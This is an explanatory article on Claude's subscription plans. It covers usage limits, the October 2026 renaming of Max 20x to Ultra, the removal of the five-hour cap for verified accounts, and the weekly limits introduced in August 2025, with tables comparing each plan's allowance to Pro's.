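# Anthropic's Claude Max and Ultra plans: the October 2026 renaming and the end of the five-hour limit

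## How Claude subscriptions measure usage

Claude is Anthropic's AI assistant. People use it on the web and in desktop and phone apps for writing, research and analysis. Programmers also use Claude Code, a coding agent that works in a terminal (a window for typing commands) or a code editor. It can carry out long tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug, with little supervision. Anthropic offers a free version of Claude, which doesn't include Claude Code, and three paid plans for individuals: Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. Each paid plan has usage limits.

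On 30 October 2026, Anthropic renamed its two larger plans, changing Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra, and kept their prices and weekly limits, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic also began removing the five-hour limit, a cap on use within any five-hour window, from Ultra accounts that pass an automatic check against fraud and abuse.

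### Why a flat price comes with limits

Anthropic pays for computing every time Claude answers, and the amount varies widely between answers. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of one. When a subscriber sends a message, the model processes it along with the conversation so far and any attached files, then writes its reply one token at a time. A one-word "thanks" at the end of a very long chat can therefore take more computing than a full paragraph at the start of a new one.

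The choice of model matters too. Customers who pay for what they use, instead of subscribing, pay Anthropic's API rates. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026* (2025), a guide last updated in December 2026, lists the cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. The most expensive, Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40. At those rates, a question sent with 20,000 tokens of earlier conversation and given a 1,000-token answer costs a quarter of a cent on Haiku and 20 cents on Fable. Prices are only a rough guide to what Anthropic spends, and they change quickly. Anthropic's *Release notes* put Opus 5, launched in July 2026, at half the price of Fable 5, and two months later describe Opus 5.5 as 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5.

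Usage also depends on the kind of work. A coding agent may read dozens of files, run tests, look at the errors and try again, all in response to one instruction. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reported that Enterprise plan users who do not code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), on the same filing, adds that the top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, which would come to less than $1,500 a month. This compares the heaviest coders with the average non-coder, so it exaggerates the ordinary gap between a programmer and an office worker. Still, a $20 plan with no cap would probably lose money on anyone who worked like those coders.

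Anthropic gave much the same reason in 2025, in less detail. It wrote in *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* that Claude needs a lot of powerful computers, especially for large attachments and long conversations, and that limits leave room for people who want to try Claude for free.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

According to Anthropic's help pages, the five-hour limit (also called the session limit) applies to a window that opens when the subscriber sends a first message. The window closes five hours later, regardless of usage, and the full allowance then returns. For example, a window that opens at 9:10 runs until 14:10. A subscriber who uses up the allowance by 11:30 has to wait two hours and forty minutes. If they instead leave at noon with half of it unused, that half does not carry over, and a message sent at 15:00 opens a new window that lasts until 20:00.

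The window has no calendar boundary, and Claude's count goes back to zero all at once. Many guides call this a rolling window, and ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* uses "rolling" to mean that the window has no calendar boundary. In a strictly rolling window, old use would drop out of the count minute by minute.

The weekly limit is a separate cap on total use over seven days. It resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to each account, regardless of when the subscriber starts work or when the subscription began. In *Claude’s (Weekly) Limits*, the blogger thinkingaides described using the last 27 minutes of a Sunday evening, expecting a new allowance at midnight. Instead, the blogger got a notice that the weekly limit had run out, with an invitation to return on Thursday at 10 a.m. or upgrade.

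The five-hour and seven-day limits apply at the same time. Anthropic explains in a guide for government customers that the five-hour window limits short bursts and the seven-day window limits the week as a whole. A subscriber who has used up the weekly allowance can be locked out until it resets, even with an untouched five-hour window. A week has room for 33 consecutive five-hour windows, but Anthropic does not publish how many full ones it takes to exhaust the weekly allowance, which is the number that matters most to a heavy user.

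Fable, Anthropic's most expensive model family on these plans, has its own additional weekly limit on Max and Ultra. Pro subscribers can use Fable only by paying extra.

All of this applies to one allowance, shared by conversations on the website, in the desktop app and on a phone, and by Claude Code, whether it runs in a terminal or in an editor such as VS Code or Cursor. An afternoon of coding can therefore use up the allowance and leave none for writing that evening. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* warns that if a programmer's computer already has an API key (a password for paying by use) in its settings, Claude Code bills usage to that key instead of drawing on the subscription.

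A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for it to reset, move to a larger plan, whose limits apply immediately, or use prepaid usage credits. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains that these credits let the subscriber keep using Claude at API rates. Claude Code also has a small grace allowance: if a subscriber reaches the five-hour limit in the middle of a response, the agent may continue briefly to finish the step in progress, and the extra use counts towards the weekly limit. Anthropic is gradually introducing this allowance, which Pro subscribers can get once a week and Max subscribers each time they reach the five-hour limit.

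### What the usage meter shows

Subscribers can track their usage on a settings page with progress bars, one for the current session and others for the week. According to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*, the bars show the share of each limit already used, the time left in the session and the time of the weekly reset. Warnings also use percentages. A typical one, quoted in Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*, gives the percentage of the weekly limit used. Claude Code's status line shows usage as a number from 0 to 100, along with a reset time.

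None of these displays gives the allowance in messages, hours or tokens. A subscriber at 60% knows that 40% remains, but 40% of what?

Reporting usage as a percentage is defensible because a count of messages or tokens would mean little. One message can count for 80 times as much usage as another of the same length, and a token on Fable counts for far more than a token on Haiku. Even identical requests can use different amounts, because Claude keeps recently used documents in a cache, a temporary store, and counts them at a reduced rate when the subscriber refers to them again. After a long break the cache expires, and the whole text counts at the full rate with the next message.

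Anthropic does have a common unit for usage, because it already converts any mix of models and tokens into dollars when it bills usage credits. It could in principle state an allowance as a dollar amount of use at API rates, but it has not done so for the subscription limits. As a result, if the bar fills faster this week than last, subscribers cannot tell from the meter whether the cause is a longer conversation, a more expensive model, an expired cache or a smaller allowance. A smaller allowance is a real possibility, because Anthropic keeps the right to adjust the limits at its discretion.

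Anthropic used to describe its usage limits more concretely. According to pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits*, Pro began in September 2023 with at least 100 messages every eight hours and moved to about 45 every five hours during 2024. Anthropic still gave the 45-message figure in September 2025, for conversations of around 200 sentences on one of its less demanding models. As of November 2026, its page on the Pro plan has no message figure.

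### The launch of Max in April 2025

Those message counts were still in use when Anthropic introduced the Max plan on 9 April 2025. Max had two tiers, which Anthropic later called Max 5x and Max 20x. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) reported that day that the first tier cost $100 a month for five times as much use as Pro, and the second cost $200 for twenty times as much. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Debuts $200-per-Month Subscription to Claude AI Model*, said that more access had been the top request from its most active users.

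Numbers such as 5x and 20x give a plan's allowance as a multiple of Pro's. At launch, Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* told subscribers to expect at least 225 short messages every five hours on the $100 tier and at least 900 on the $200 tier. These are 5 and 20 times 45, the implied figure for Pro.

Until Anthropic added a weekly limit in August 2025, the five-hour limit was the only fixed cap. Anthropic also warned that it might restrict subscribers who used more than 50 sessions in a month. By July 2025 it was calling this a flexible benchmark, which it would apply case by case, and noting that 50 sessions could mean up to 250 hours of use. Fifty sessions is generous for a person at a keyboard, enough for two a day on 25 days of the month, but an agent running day and night would use them up in less than eleven days.

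The guideline of 50 sessions was the same for both tiers, so the $200 tier kept its fourfold advantage over the $100 tier over a month as well as within a session. By December 2025 Anthropic had removed the guideline from its Max page and reserved a general right to impose weekly and monthly caps. The page still listed the figures of 225 and 900 messages.

### What a multiplier can tell a buyer

Anthropic still describes its larger plans by comparison with Pro. The plan table that Anthropic published in November 2026 gives these figures:

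| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1x | 1x | Only with usage credits |
| Max | $100 | 5x | 5x | Up to half of the weekly limit |
| Ultra | $200 | None for verified accounts | 10x | Up to half of the weekly limit |

Pro subscribers can use the table to decide whether to upgrade. Someone whose normal work uses up Pro's weekly allowance in two days would take ten days to use up Max's at the same pace, so Max is enough and Ultra is more than they need. On monthly billing, all three plans cost $20 a month for each Pro-sized weekly allowance, so the larger plans give no bulk discount on weekly usage. The lowest rate is for Pro subscribers who pay $200 for a full year, which works out to less than $17 a month. The larger plans offer more capacity in a single account, along with extras such as Fable, priority at busy times and monthly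 API credits.

A newcomer learns much less from the multiplier, because someone who has never used Pro cannot work out from the table whether Max will cover a week of programming. The multiplier also doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of usage. If Anthropic cut Pro's allowance by a fifth, Max's would also fall by a fifth and would still be five times Pro's.

A usage multiplier also depends on the period it covers, which Anthropic has not always stated. In June 2025 Anthropic's sales page for Max, *Where builders push boundaries*, advertised "up to 20x more usage", and by late July Anthropic had added "per session". In November 2025 Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?* still listed 20 times more usage than Pro without giving a period. The omission made little difference while the five-hour limit was the only fixed cap, but a plan with two limits can have two multipliers. For the $200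 plan, the 20 in Max 20x referred to the five-hour session, while the weekly allowance, which the renaming did not change, is ten times Pro's.

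## The renaming and the lifted limit of October 2026

Anthropic announced the new plan names on the social network X on Friday 30 October 2026. It moved subscribers' accounts to the new names automatically. The table compares the three paid plans before and after the announcement, with each limit given as a multiple of Pro's.

| Name until 30 October | Name since | Monthly price | Five-hour limit before | Five-hour limit now | Weekly limit before and now |
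|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Pro | $20 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| Max 5x | Max | $100 | 5x | 5x | 5x |
| Max 20x | Ultra | $200 | 20x | None for verified accounts | 10x |

Apart from the names, only the five-hour limit on the $200 plan changed. For Max 5x subscribers, the main change was a simpler name, as 梦瑶 (2026) noted in *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”*. Nothing changed for Pro subscribers. Anthropic then left the limits alone for at least a few weeks. The plan table on its website listed the same limits on 25 November as on 9 November.

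### What "20x" described

Mike Overell, who leads product for Claude subscriptions, apologised and said that the "20x" in Max 20x described the five-hour limit, while Anthropic had set the weekly limit at ten times Pro's. A buyer could easily have assumed that the plan offered twenty times as much of everything. Max 5x did not have this problem, because both of its limits were five times Pro's.

Anthropic's older help pages fit this explanation. In May 2025, Anthropic already promised "20x more usage than Pro", but there was no weekly limit then, so the 20x could not have referred to one. Anthropic later added "per session" to the description.

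However, the plan's name never included "per session". Anthropic kept the name for more than a year after introducing weekly limits in August 2025, and dropped it during a lawsuit over the wording. Overell's account explains where the number came from, but not why Anthropic took so long to replace the name.

The old names also made the $200 plan look like a better deal than it was over a week, because "5x" and "20x" suggested four times the usage for twice the price. The current plan table lists weekly limits of 5x for Max and 10x for Ultra, so twice the price buys twice the weekly usage.

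### How Anthropic verifies an Ultra account

An Ultra account keeps a temporary five-hour limit until Anthropic has verified it. *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* (林, 2026) reports that Anthropic's help page *What is the Ultra plan?* gives the purpose as preventing fraud and abuse. Verification is automatic and considers factors such as the account's history and past payments. 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026) lists the same two factors.

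Anthropic removed the limit in stages. EconoTimes reported that the first stage included most current subscribers, but newer accounts could still have the limit. Anthropic emails the holders of these newer accounts when it lifts their limit, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026).

Subscribers can also check under Settings > Usage. An unverified account has a progress bar labelled "Current session", which tracks the five-hour limit. Once the account is verified, this bar disappears and the weekly bars remain.

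Ultra subscribers also go through a phone number check at checkout. 林 reports that this is a separate step and that completing it does not remove the five-hour limit. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, the ordinary check for new accounts uses a six-digit code sent by text message, and the same number can be used for up to three accounts. A phone check would not be enough because entering the code shows only that someone has access to a working mobile phone, not that they own the card they are paying with or that their earlier payments went through.

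Stolen cards are one plausible reason for caution. Without a five-hour limit, someone could subscribe with a stolen card and use a week's allowance in one sitting, before the owner noticed the charge. A five-hour limit slows this down and also makes an account less useful to a reseller who shares one login among many customers, since together they would reach the limit quickly.

Honest new customers also have to wait for verification, and Anthropic has not published a fixed number of days for it, according to 林. Anthropic's plan table doesn't give the size of the temporary limit either. It has only a footnote saying that verified accounts have no five-hour limit. Somebody who pays $200 mainly to avoid the five-hour limit may therefore start with one. A week of verification would take up about a quarter of the first month.

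### How the two limits fit together

Anthropic doesn't publish Pro's allowance for a five-hour window or for a week, but the multipliers are enough to compare the plans. If Pro's allowance is *s* for one window and *W* for one week, a Pro subscriber who uses every window in full reaches the weekly limit after *W/s* windows.

A Max subscriber has 5*s* per window and 5*W* per week, and so reaches the weekly limit after *W/s* full windows, the same number as on Pro. The old Max 20x had 20*s* per window and 10*W* per week, so subscribers on the most expensive plan reached the weekly limit after *W*/(2*s*) full windows, half as many as everyone else.

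They still got ten times as much weekly usage as a Pro subscriber, but each full session took up twice as large a share of their weekly allowance.

Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is ten times *s*, though the real number could be quite different. Pro and Max subscribers would run out after ten full windows, and a Max 20x subscriber after five, each using 20% of the weekly limit.

The five-hour limit also set a minimum time for using up the weekly allowance. A Max 20x subscriber could have spent the first window's allowance in an hour, but would then have had to wait four hours for the next window. The fifth window could not open until 20 hours after the first. On Max, where using the weekly allowance takes ten windows in this example, the last window cannot open until 45 hours after the first. A verified Ultra subscriber can use the whole weekly allowance as fast as Claude can work through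 it.

Pro and Max subscribers can estimate the real ratio between the weekly and session limits from their usage page by noting the weekly bar at the start of a session, using the whole session, and checking how far the weekly bar has moved. If it has risen by 8 percentage points, a week holds about twelve and a half full sessions, assuming both bars weigh models and tokens in the same way. Repeating the test could also reveal a change in one of the limits, but not a cut that reduced both by the same proportion. Verified Ultra subscribers can't run the test because they no longer have a session bar.

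### Who gains from the change

Lifting the five-hour limit helps people who want to use a lot of Claude in a short time. In the example above, a Max 20x subscriber reached the limit only after using a fifth of the week's allowance in one window, so subscribers who never used that much in one window gain nothing from the change.

The next table shows the same example for four working patterns, on the assumption that the subscriber opens a window when work starts and another as soon as that one closes. A ten-hour day therefore has two windows.

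| Working pattern | Share of the week's allowance available on Max 20x | Share available on verified Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary weekdays, 20% a day | 100% | 100% |
| Two ten-hour days before a deadline | 80% | 100% |
| One ten-hour Saturday | 40% | 100% |
| Coding agents running for one eight-hour night | 40% | 100% |

The weekly limit hasn't changed, but some subscribers can now use more of it. People who program on Saturdays or leave agents running overnight gain the most. The five-hour limit on Max 20x would have kept them from using more than 40% of their weekly allowance, but on Ultra they can use all of it.

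The size of this gain depends on the unknown ratio. If a week held 20 of Pro's windows instead of 10, the Saturday programmer could have used only 20% of the weekly allowance on Max 20x, and the gain would be fivefold. If it held four, two windows would have used up the week's allowance, and the change would save some waiting but provide no extra usage.

For people who spread their work out, the main benefit is fewer interruptions on unusually busy days. 智东西 describes developers who often reached the limit while writing or debugging code and had to stop. After a two-hour wait, a programmer can lose more time remembering what they were doing with a half-fixed bug. Fewer interruptions also help with long tasks that Claude carries out in the background, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, which a subscriber may start just before leaving the desk.

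Verified subscribers also no longer need to plan their day around the five-hour windows. Under the five-hour limit, someone who works from 9:00 to 19:00 can get three windows instead of two by sending Claude a short message at 7:00. The first window then closes at noon and the second at 17:00. Pro and Max subscribers can still use an early message in this way.

There is little evidence so far on how common such concentrated use is. 林 cites an analysis by Maborak Technologies, a Canadian company, that used one subscriber's Claude Code records from October to discuss how intensive use can cluster in a few working sessions. As 林 points out, a single subscriber's records can't show how long other Ultra accounts will last.

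Subscribers who already used their full weekly allowance on Max 20x won't get any more usage, and they may run out sooner. Without the five-hour limit, they have to pace themselves. A subscriber who works five days a week can aim to use no more than 20% of the weekly allowance per day and check the weekly bar before starting a large job.

Running out for the week is much worse than running out for a few hours, because a subscriber who uses everything on the first day after a reset may have to wait almost seven days for the next one. The old five-hour limit gave only modest protection against this. Under it, the Max 20x subscriber in the example could run out 20 hours after the reset and then wait just over six days. Removing the limit lengthens the longest possible wait by less than a day.

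### What a weekly allowance costs

Each Pro-sized weekly allowance costs $20 a month on all three plans. The name Max 20x implied a price of $10 ($200 divided by 20), but the 20x multiple applied only to the five-hour limit.

In effect, Max 20x offered a discount on speed. It cost $200 and provided ten Pro-sized weekly allowances, the same as two separate $100 plans, but it allowed 20*s* per five-hour window instead of 10*s*. Ultra has no five-hour limit for verified accounts. Moving up from Max costs an extra $100 a month, which buys five more Pro-sized weekly allowances at the usual price, with no separate charge for removing the limit.

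Whether Ultra is worth the extra $100 a month depends on which limit a subscriber reaches. Ultra doubles the weekly allowance, which helps Max subscribers who regularly run out for the week. Those who reach only the five-hour limit can stay on Max and buy usage credits to keep working until it resets. This is cheaper if the credits cost less than $100 a month, at least for people who have no use for the additional API credits that come with Ultra. At API rates, $100 pays for 500 Fable questions at 20 cents each.

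Ultra, like Max, is available only as a monthly subscription, as IT之家's *Anthropic Claude Max 20x 订阅更名 Ultra，已验证账户无五小时限制* (2026) reported. It therefore has no annual discount, and a full year costs $2,400 before tax. This is the web price, and subscribers who pay through a phone's app store may be charged a different amount.

Subscribers can move from Max to Ultra in the middle of a month. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* explains that they pay a prorated charge for the rest of the billing cycle. Halfway through the month, that should be about $50, half the difference in price. People who move from an annual Pro plan to Max get credit for any unused balance above the price of Max, but only if they keep the same billing address. Google Play subscribers instead pay the full price of the new plan and receive the unused value of the old one as extra days.

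### What still limits use

The weekly limit matters more on Ultra than it used to, because it is now the only general cap on a verified account. Anthropic lists several settings that affect how quickly subscribers reach it. A higher effort level, which makes Claude work harder on an answer, uses more tokens, as do connected apps and web searches. Very long conversations also use more, because Claude summarises earlier messages to make room for new ones. With a five-hour limit, a subscriber who left on a setting that uses more tokens by mistake would find out when the session ended, but on a verified Ultra account the same mistake could use up the week's allowance.

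Fable has a tighter limit. Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. That half is five times Pro's entire weekly allowance, or as much as a Max subscriber can use on all models together. A verified account can now also use this half in one sitting, and then spend the other half on Anthropic's other models, such as Opus and Sonnet.

Anthropic says that subscribers who have turned on usage credits switch to paid usage once they reach any of their plan's limits, including the one for Fable. Someone who keeps working with Fable could therefore start paying API rates while half of their weekly allowance is still available for other models. Claude shows the message "Now using credits" when this happens.

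The lifted limit can also save money for verified subscribers who use credits. On Max 20x, a subscriber could use up the five-hour allowance in an intensive afternoon and then have to pay for further work until the window closed, even with most of the week's allowance left. On a verified Ultra account, subscribers start paying only when they reach the weekly limit or the Fable limit.

An agent that keeps working overnight could run up a large bill. Usage credits are prepaid, so spending normally stops when the balance reaches zero. But subscribers can turn on automatic reloading, which buys more credits whenever the balance falls below a chosen amount, and they can set their monthly spending limit to unlimited. Someone who does both has no cap on what an unattended agent can spend, while a finite monthly limit caps spending even with automatic reloading on.

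Some subscribers also have a limit reset, which restores an allowance to full before the scheduled time. They can use it on either the five-hour limit or the weekly limits, but on a verified Ultra account only the weekly limits remain. A reset is most useful when the weekly allowance is almost gone, since using it at 50% recovers only half a week's usage. At Ultra's price, a full week's allowance is worth about $46.

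### Monthly API credits

Max and Ultra also include $100 and $200 of API credits a month, respectively, equal to their subscription prices. These credits pay for programs that call Claude directly and can't extend the subscription's limits. They are easy to confuse with usage credits, which let a subscriber continue in the Claude app or Claude Code after reaching a limit.

Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* dates these credits to 7 October 2026, three weeks before the renaming. They cover the API and Claude Managed Agents, a service for running agents. They also cover the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and `claude -p`, a command for running Claude Code from a script, if the subscriber uses them with an API key from a linked developer account. If the subscriber signs in with the Claude plan instead, use of either counts toward the subscription's limits.

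The credits can be worth a lot to a programmer who runs automated jobs. At the API rates for Fable 5.2, $200 pays for 25 million tokens read or 5 million written. Moving scripts to an API key would leave the weekly allowance free for interactive work. A developer who already spends $200 a month on the API could recover the whole cost of Ultra by using the credits instead. The credits are worth nothing to someone who only chats with Claude.

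### What Anthropic can still change

Anthropic can adjust the limits of any plan, including Ultra, at its discretion. Its examples include weekly and monthly caps and restrictions on particular models or features. None of the individual plans currently lists a monthly cap, so this wording allows Anthropic to add a new kind of limit as well as change the existing ones. Anthropic can also change the plans and their prices, and it doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service.

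A subscriber who chooses Ultra because it has no five-hour limit is relying on Anthropic not to bring the limit back. Monthly billing reduces this risk, since anyone unhappy with a change can cancel and lose at most the rest of that month.

### Reactions and timing

Chinese technology press coverage of the lifted limit was mostly favourable. 梦瑶 called it a real change for the $200 plan and welcomed the end of an annoying restriction. 智东西 said it removed a frustration for many developers, but pointed out that Pro and Max subscribers would keep their five-hour limits.

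Some replies on X were less kind. One user joked that Fable would use up the five-hour limit so quickly that the only solution was to buy the $200 plan. The joke is fair, because Anthropic removed the limit only for its highest-paying individual subscribers, which gives people on the cheaper plans another reason to upgrade.

Tibo, who heads Codex and ChatGPT at Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, also replied, suggesting that Anthropic had better announce a 28-day reset. OpenAI had raised its own limits the day before. 梦瑶 took the comment to mean he was unimpressed. Journalists picked out these few posts, so they are weak evidence of what most subscribers thought.

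The most serious criticism is that Anthropic left the weekly limit at ten times Pro's, so subscribers who had expected twenty times Pro's usage over a week still don't get it. The new name does make the plan easier to understand, and lifting the five-hour limit makes the allowance easier to use.

The announcement came a week before a court hearing in the lawsuit over "20x". According to 智东西, Anthropic had also filed on 26 October for a stock market listing and was aiming for the week of 16 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. 智东西 interpreted the new terms as an attempt to win and keep users as competition grew. The dates alone don't show whether the hearing or the listing influenced the decision.

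## The weekly limits introduced in August 2025

In July 2025, less than four months after launching the $200 Max plan, Anthropic announced the weekly limit that now matters so much on Ultra.

### What Anthropic announced

In July 2025, some Claude Code users began reaching their limits much sooner than they expected. KnowTechie reported that subscribers on the $200 plan were getting the message "Claude usage limit reached" and a countdown to the next reset. One subscriber said they could not have sent 900 messages, the number Anthropic advertised for five hours, in 30 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged problems but did not explain them, according to ITdaily's *Anthropic rolls out new weekly rate limits for Claude Pro and Max*.

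On 28 July, Anthropic emailed subscribers to announce weekly limits, which would start on 28 August and apply alongside the five-hour limit. *Anthropic adds weekly limits to Claude, cites abuses* (Stark, 2025) reproduced the email to Max 20x subscribers. In it, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code had seen "unprecedented growth", that some people were sharing accounts or reselling access, and that others were running Claude in the background around the clock. Anthropic said these uses left less capacity for everyone else.

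Anthropic also posted the news on X, where it wrote that one user had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even $20,000 would pay for more than eight years of that plan.

Anthropic could close accounts that were shared or resold because this broke its rules, but running an agent all night did not break them. Anthropic called such uses remarkable and said it wanted to make them possible, but a few were very expensive to support. A weekly cap limits what any one account can cost Anthropic, whether it belongs to a reseller or an enthusiastic programmer.

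Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, based on usage at the time. It did not give separate figures for each plan. Heavy users tend to buy the larger plans, so the share affected was probably higher on Max than on Pro.

There were two weekly limits, one on total use and another on Opus 4, then Anthropic's most expensive model. Max 20x subscribers who reached a limit could buy more usage at API rates. *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, a post by thebestmoshe on the forum Hacker News, reproduces the email to Max 5x subscribers, which did not mention buying more usage.

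### The weekly hours

Anthropic's emails gave each group of subscribers an estimate in hours, which today's usage meter does not provide. Kahn's *Complaint for Damages, Restitution, and Equitable Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit over "20x", quotes the figures from all three emails. Sonnet 4 was Anthropic's cheaper model for everyday coding.

| Plan | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Opus 4, hours a week |
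|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | No figure |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 24–40 |

Pro has no figure for Opus because its subscribers could not use Opus 4 in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max Plan*.

The Max 20x range starts at 240 hours a week, although a week has only 168 hours. A programmer can run several copies of Claude Code at once, each on a different task, so the figures make sense only if each copy's hours are counted separately. Six copies running through a 40-hour working week would use 240 hours. Anthropic warned that people who ran several copies at once would reach their limits sooner.

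Counted this way, the limits restricted continuous use less than the announcement suggested. One copy running Sonnet all week would use 168 hours, well below the lowest estimate for Max 20x. The same copy running Opus would reach its limit within two days. People who relied on Opus or ran several agents at once, including resellers with many customers on one account, were the most likely to notice the new limits.

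Each subscriber received only the figures for their own plan, but *Why Claude Code is capping power users* (Sawers, 2025) listed the hours for all three plans on 5 August, and a Geeky Gadgets (2025) guide repeated them in September. Anthropic gave later buyers less information, as its page on Max usage listed no weekly figure in December 2025.

### How the hours compare with today's multipliers

Max 5x offered 3.5 times as many weekly Sonnet hours as Pro (140 to 280, compared with 40 to 80), and Max 20x offered 6 times as many as Pro. Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x but offered only 1.7 times as many Sonnet hours. It offered 1.6 times as many Opus hours as Max 5x at the bottom of the ranges and 1.1 times as many at the top.

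Anthropic now says that Max includes five times Pro's weekly usage. 林 reports that Anthropic puts the $200 plan at ten times Pro's, the same figure that Overell gave. If those multiples had applied to the 2025 estimates, Max 5x would have had 200–400 hours of Sonnet and Max 20x 400–800. The actual estimates were 30% and 40% lower, respectively.

Anthropic's five-hour estimates from the same month, by contrast, matched the plan names. Pro subscribers could expect 10–40 Claude Code prompts per window, Max 5x subscribers five times as many (50–200) and Max 20x subscribers 20 times as many (200–800).

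### Possible explanations for the gap

The width of the estimated ranges probably does not explain why the ratio between Max 5x and Pro was 3.5 rather than five. The ranges do allow for today's multipliers. For example, a Pro subscriber with 40 hours and a Max 5x subscriber with 200 would both fall within them, a fivefold difference. But Anthropic attributed the spread to things like the size of the codebase and the subscriber's settings, so a programmer who upgraded and kept doing the same work would presumably stay at about the same point in the range, and both ends give a ratio of 3.5. Rounding cannot explain the difference either, since 200–400 is just as round as 140–280.

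A better version of this explanation is that an hour of work used more of the allowance on the larger plans. Anthropic recommended Pro for small projects, typically under 1,000 lines of code, and Max for larger ones, which take more tokens to read. If the average Max 5x subscriber used 43% more per hour than the average Pro subscriber, five times the allowance would last 3.5 times as long. The average Max 20x subscriber would have to use 67% more than the average Pro subscriber. That is possible, but Anthropic did not adjust its five-hour estimates in this way, even though they covered the same subscribers.

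The Sonnet hours may not have been the whole allowance on Max, because Anthropic told subscribers to expect a certain number of hours of Sonnet "and" of Opus. If subscribers could use both, the Opus hours have to be added before comparing the plans. In July 2025, Opus used up the limits about five times as fast as Sonnet, so the 15 Opus hours on Max 5x were equivalent to about 75 Sonnet hours. Adding these to the plan's 140 Sonnet hours gives about 215, or 5.4 times the 40 hours on Pro.

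| Plan | Multiple of Pro, Sonnet only | Multiple of Pro, Sonnet plus Opus | Weekly multiple stated now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max 5x, now Max | 3.5 | 5.4–5.7 | 5 |
| Max 20x, now Ultra | 6 | 8.5–9 | 10 |

The totals come close to the current multiples, but the calculation assumes that "and" meant subscribers got both the full Sonnet hours and the Opus hours. Anthropic may instead have meant that a subscriber could use the full Sonnet hours only by not using Opus, in which case the ratios would again be 3.5 and 6. Sawers describes the Opus limit as a stricter limit within the overall one, which is compatible with either reading. Even if the hours should be added together, Max 20x had much less than twice the Opus hours of Max 5x.

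According to pforret's timeline, in early 2026 Anthropic removed the separate Opus cap for people with access to Opus 4.5, a newer model, and raised the overall limits on Max. The aim was to let Max subscribers use roughly as many tokens on Opus as they could previously use on Sonnet. The timeline lists no matching increase for Pro, so Max's limits should have risen relative to Pro's.

The increase may have been large enough to close the gap. By spring 2026, Opus was using up limits only about twice as fast as Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. At that rate, Anthropic would have had to roughly double Max's overall limit to meet its aim, which is more than the 43% increase needed to get from 3.5 to 5 or the 67% needed to get from 6 to 10.

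The later increases in 2026 can't explain the change in ratio, because they applied to both Pro and Max. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* added 50%, and MindStudio's *Claude Code's September Rate Limit Change Is a Cut* reports a permanent 25% increase that began in September.

Later changes are the best supported of the three explanations. One was a reported increase for Max alone. Another, the end of the separate Opus cap, explains why the low Opus ratios no longer apply. The explanation is still incomplete because Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. Raising both Max plans by the same percentage would have left Max 20x at 1.7 times Max 5x, but it is now twice as large. Either Anthropic must have raised the $200 plan by more, or the Sonnet hours must have understated its allowance from the start. The mix of models could account for part of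 that.

The weekly allowance on Max 20x is still less than twenty times Pro's. Even the most generous comparison, between the top of the Max 20x range for both models and the bottom of Pro's range, gives a ratio of 17.

### How subscribers reacted in July and August

Many subscribers disliked the announcement. VentureBeat reported complaints that Anthropic was punishing heavy users for the abuses of a few, though others accepted that it had little choice when people used the service so much.

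One Hacker News commenter did not expect to reach the weekly limit but still worried about it, because losing Claude for several days would be much worse than waiting a few hours. The commenter would have found a reset every 36 hours or so easier to accept. The commenter also said that "less than 5%" could mean one user in 20, a larger share than companies usually mention in such announcements.

The lack of a usage meter annoyed people more than the cap. Without one, subscribers couldn't tell on a Wednesday whether they had used a third of their allowance or nearly all of it, and several said this would make them use less than they had paid for. Some suspected that Anthropic wanted that. Another commenter thought it more likely that a meter was planned but not yet built. Anthropic had added one by the start of October.

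One heavy user on the $200 plan described working with Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week, with one copy of Claude Code and nothing running overnight. A tool estimated that this usage would have cost about $120 a day at API rates, and $1,800 for the month so far, nine times the subscription price. The subscriber did not consider this extreme, and the new limits might not have affected them, because 20 hours of Opus a week is below the 24 that Anthropic gave as the low end for Max 20x. API rates are higher than Anthropic's own costs, so the estimate does not show how much money the company lost, but it does suggest that the limits still allowed a lot of cheap usage.

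Sawers cites a subscriber who was happy to pay for a good product but wanted to know how Anthropic measured an "hour", and who noticed that the Opus hours did not double with the price. But in a Reddit discussion titled "RIP Claude Code", several people called the new limits reasonable and rejected the accusation of bait-and-switch.

### The complaints of autumn 2025

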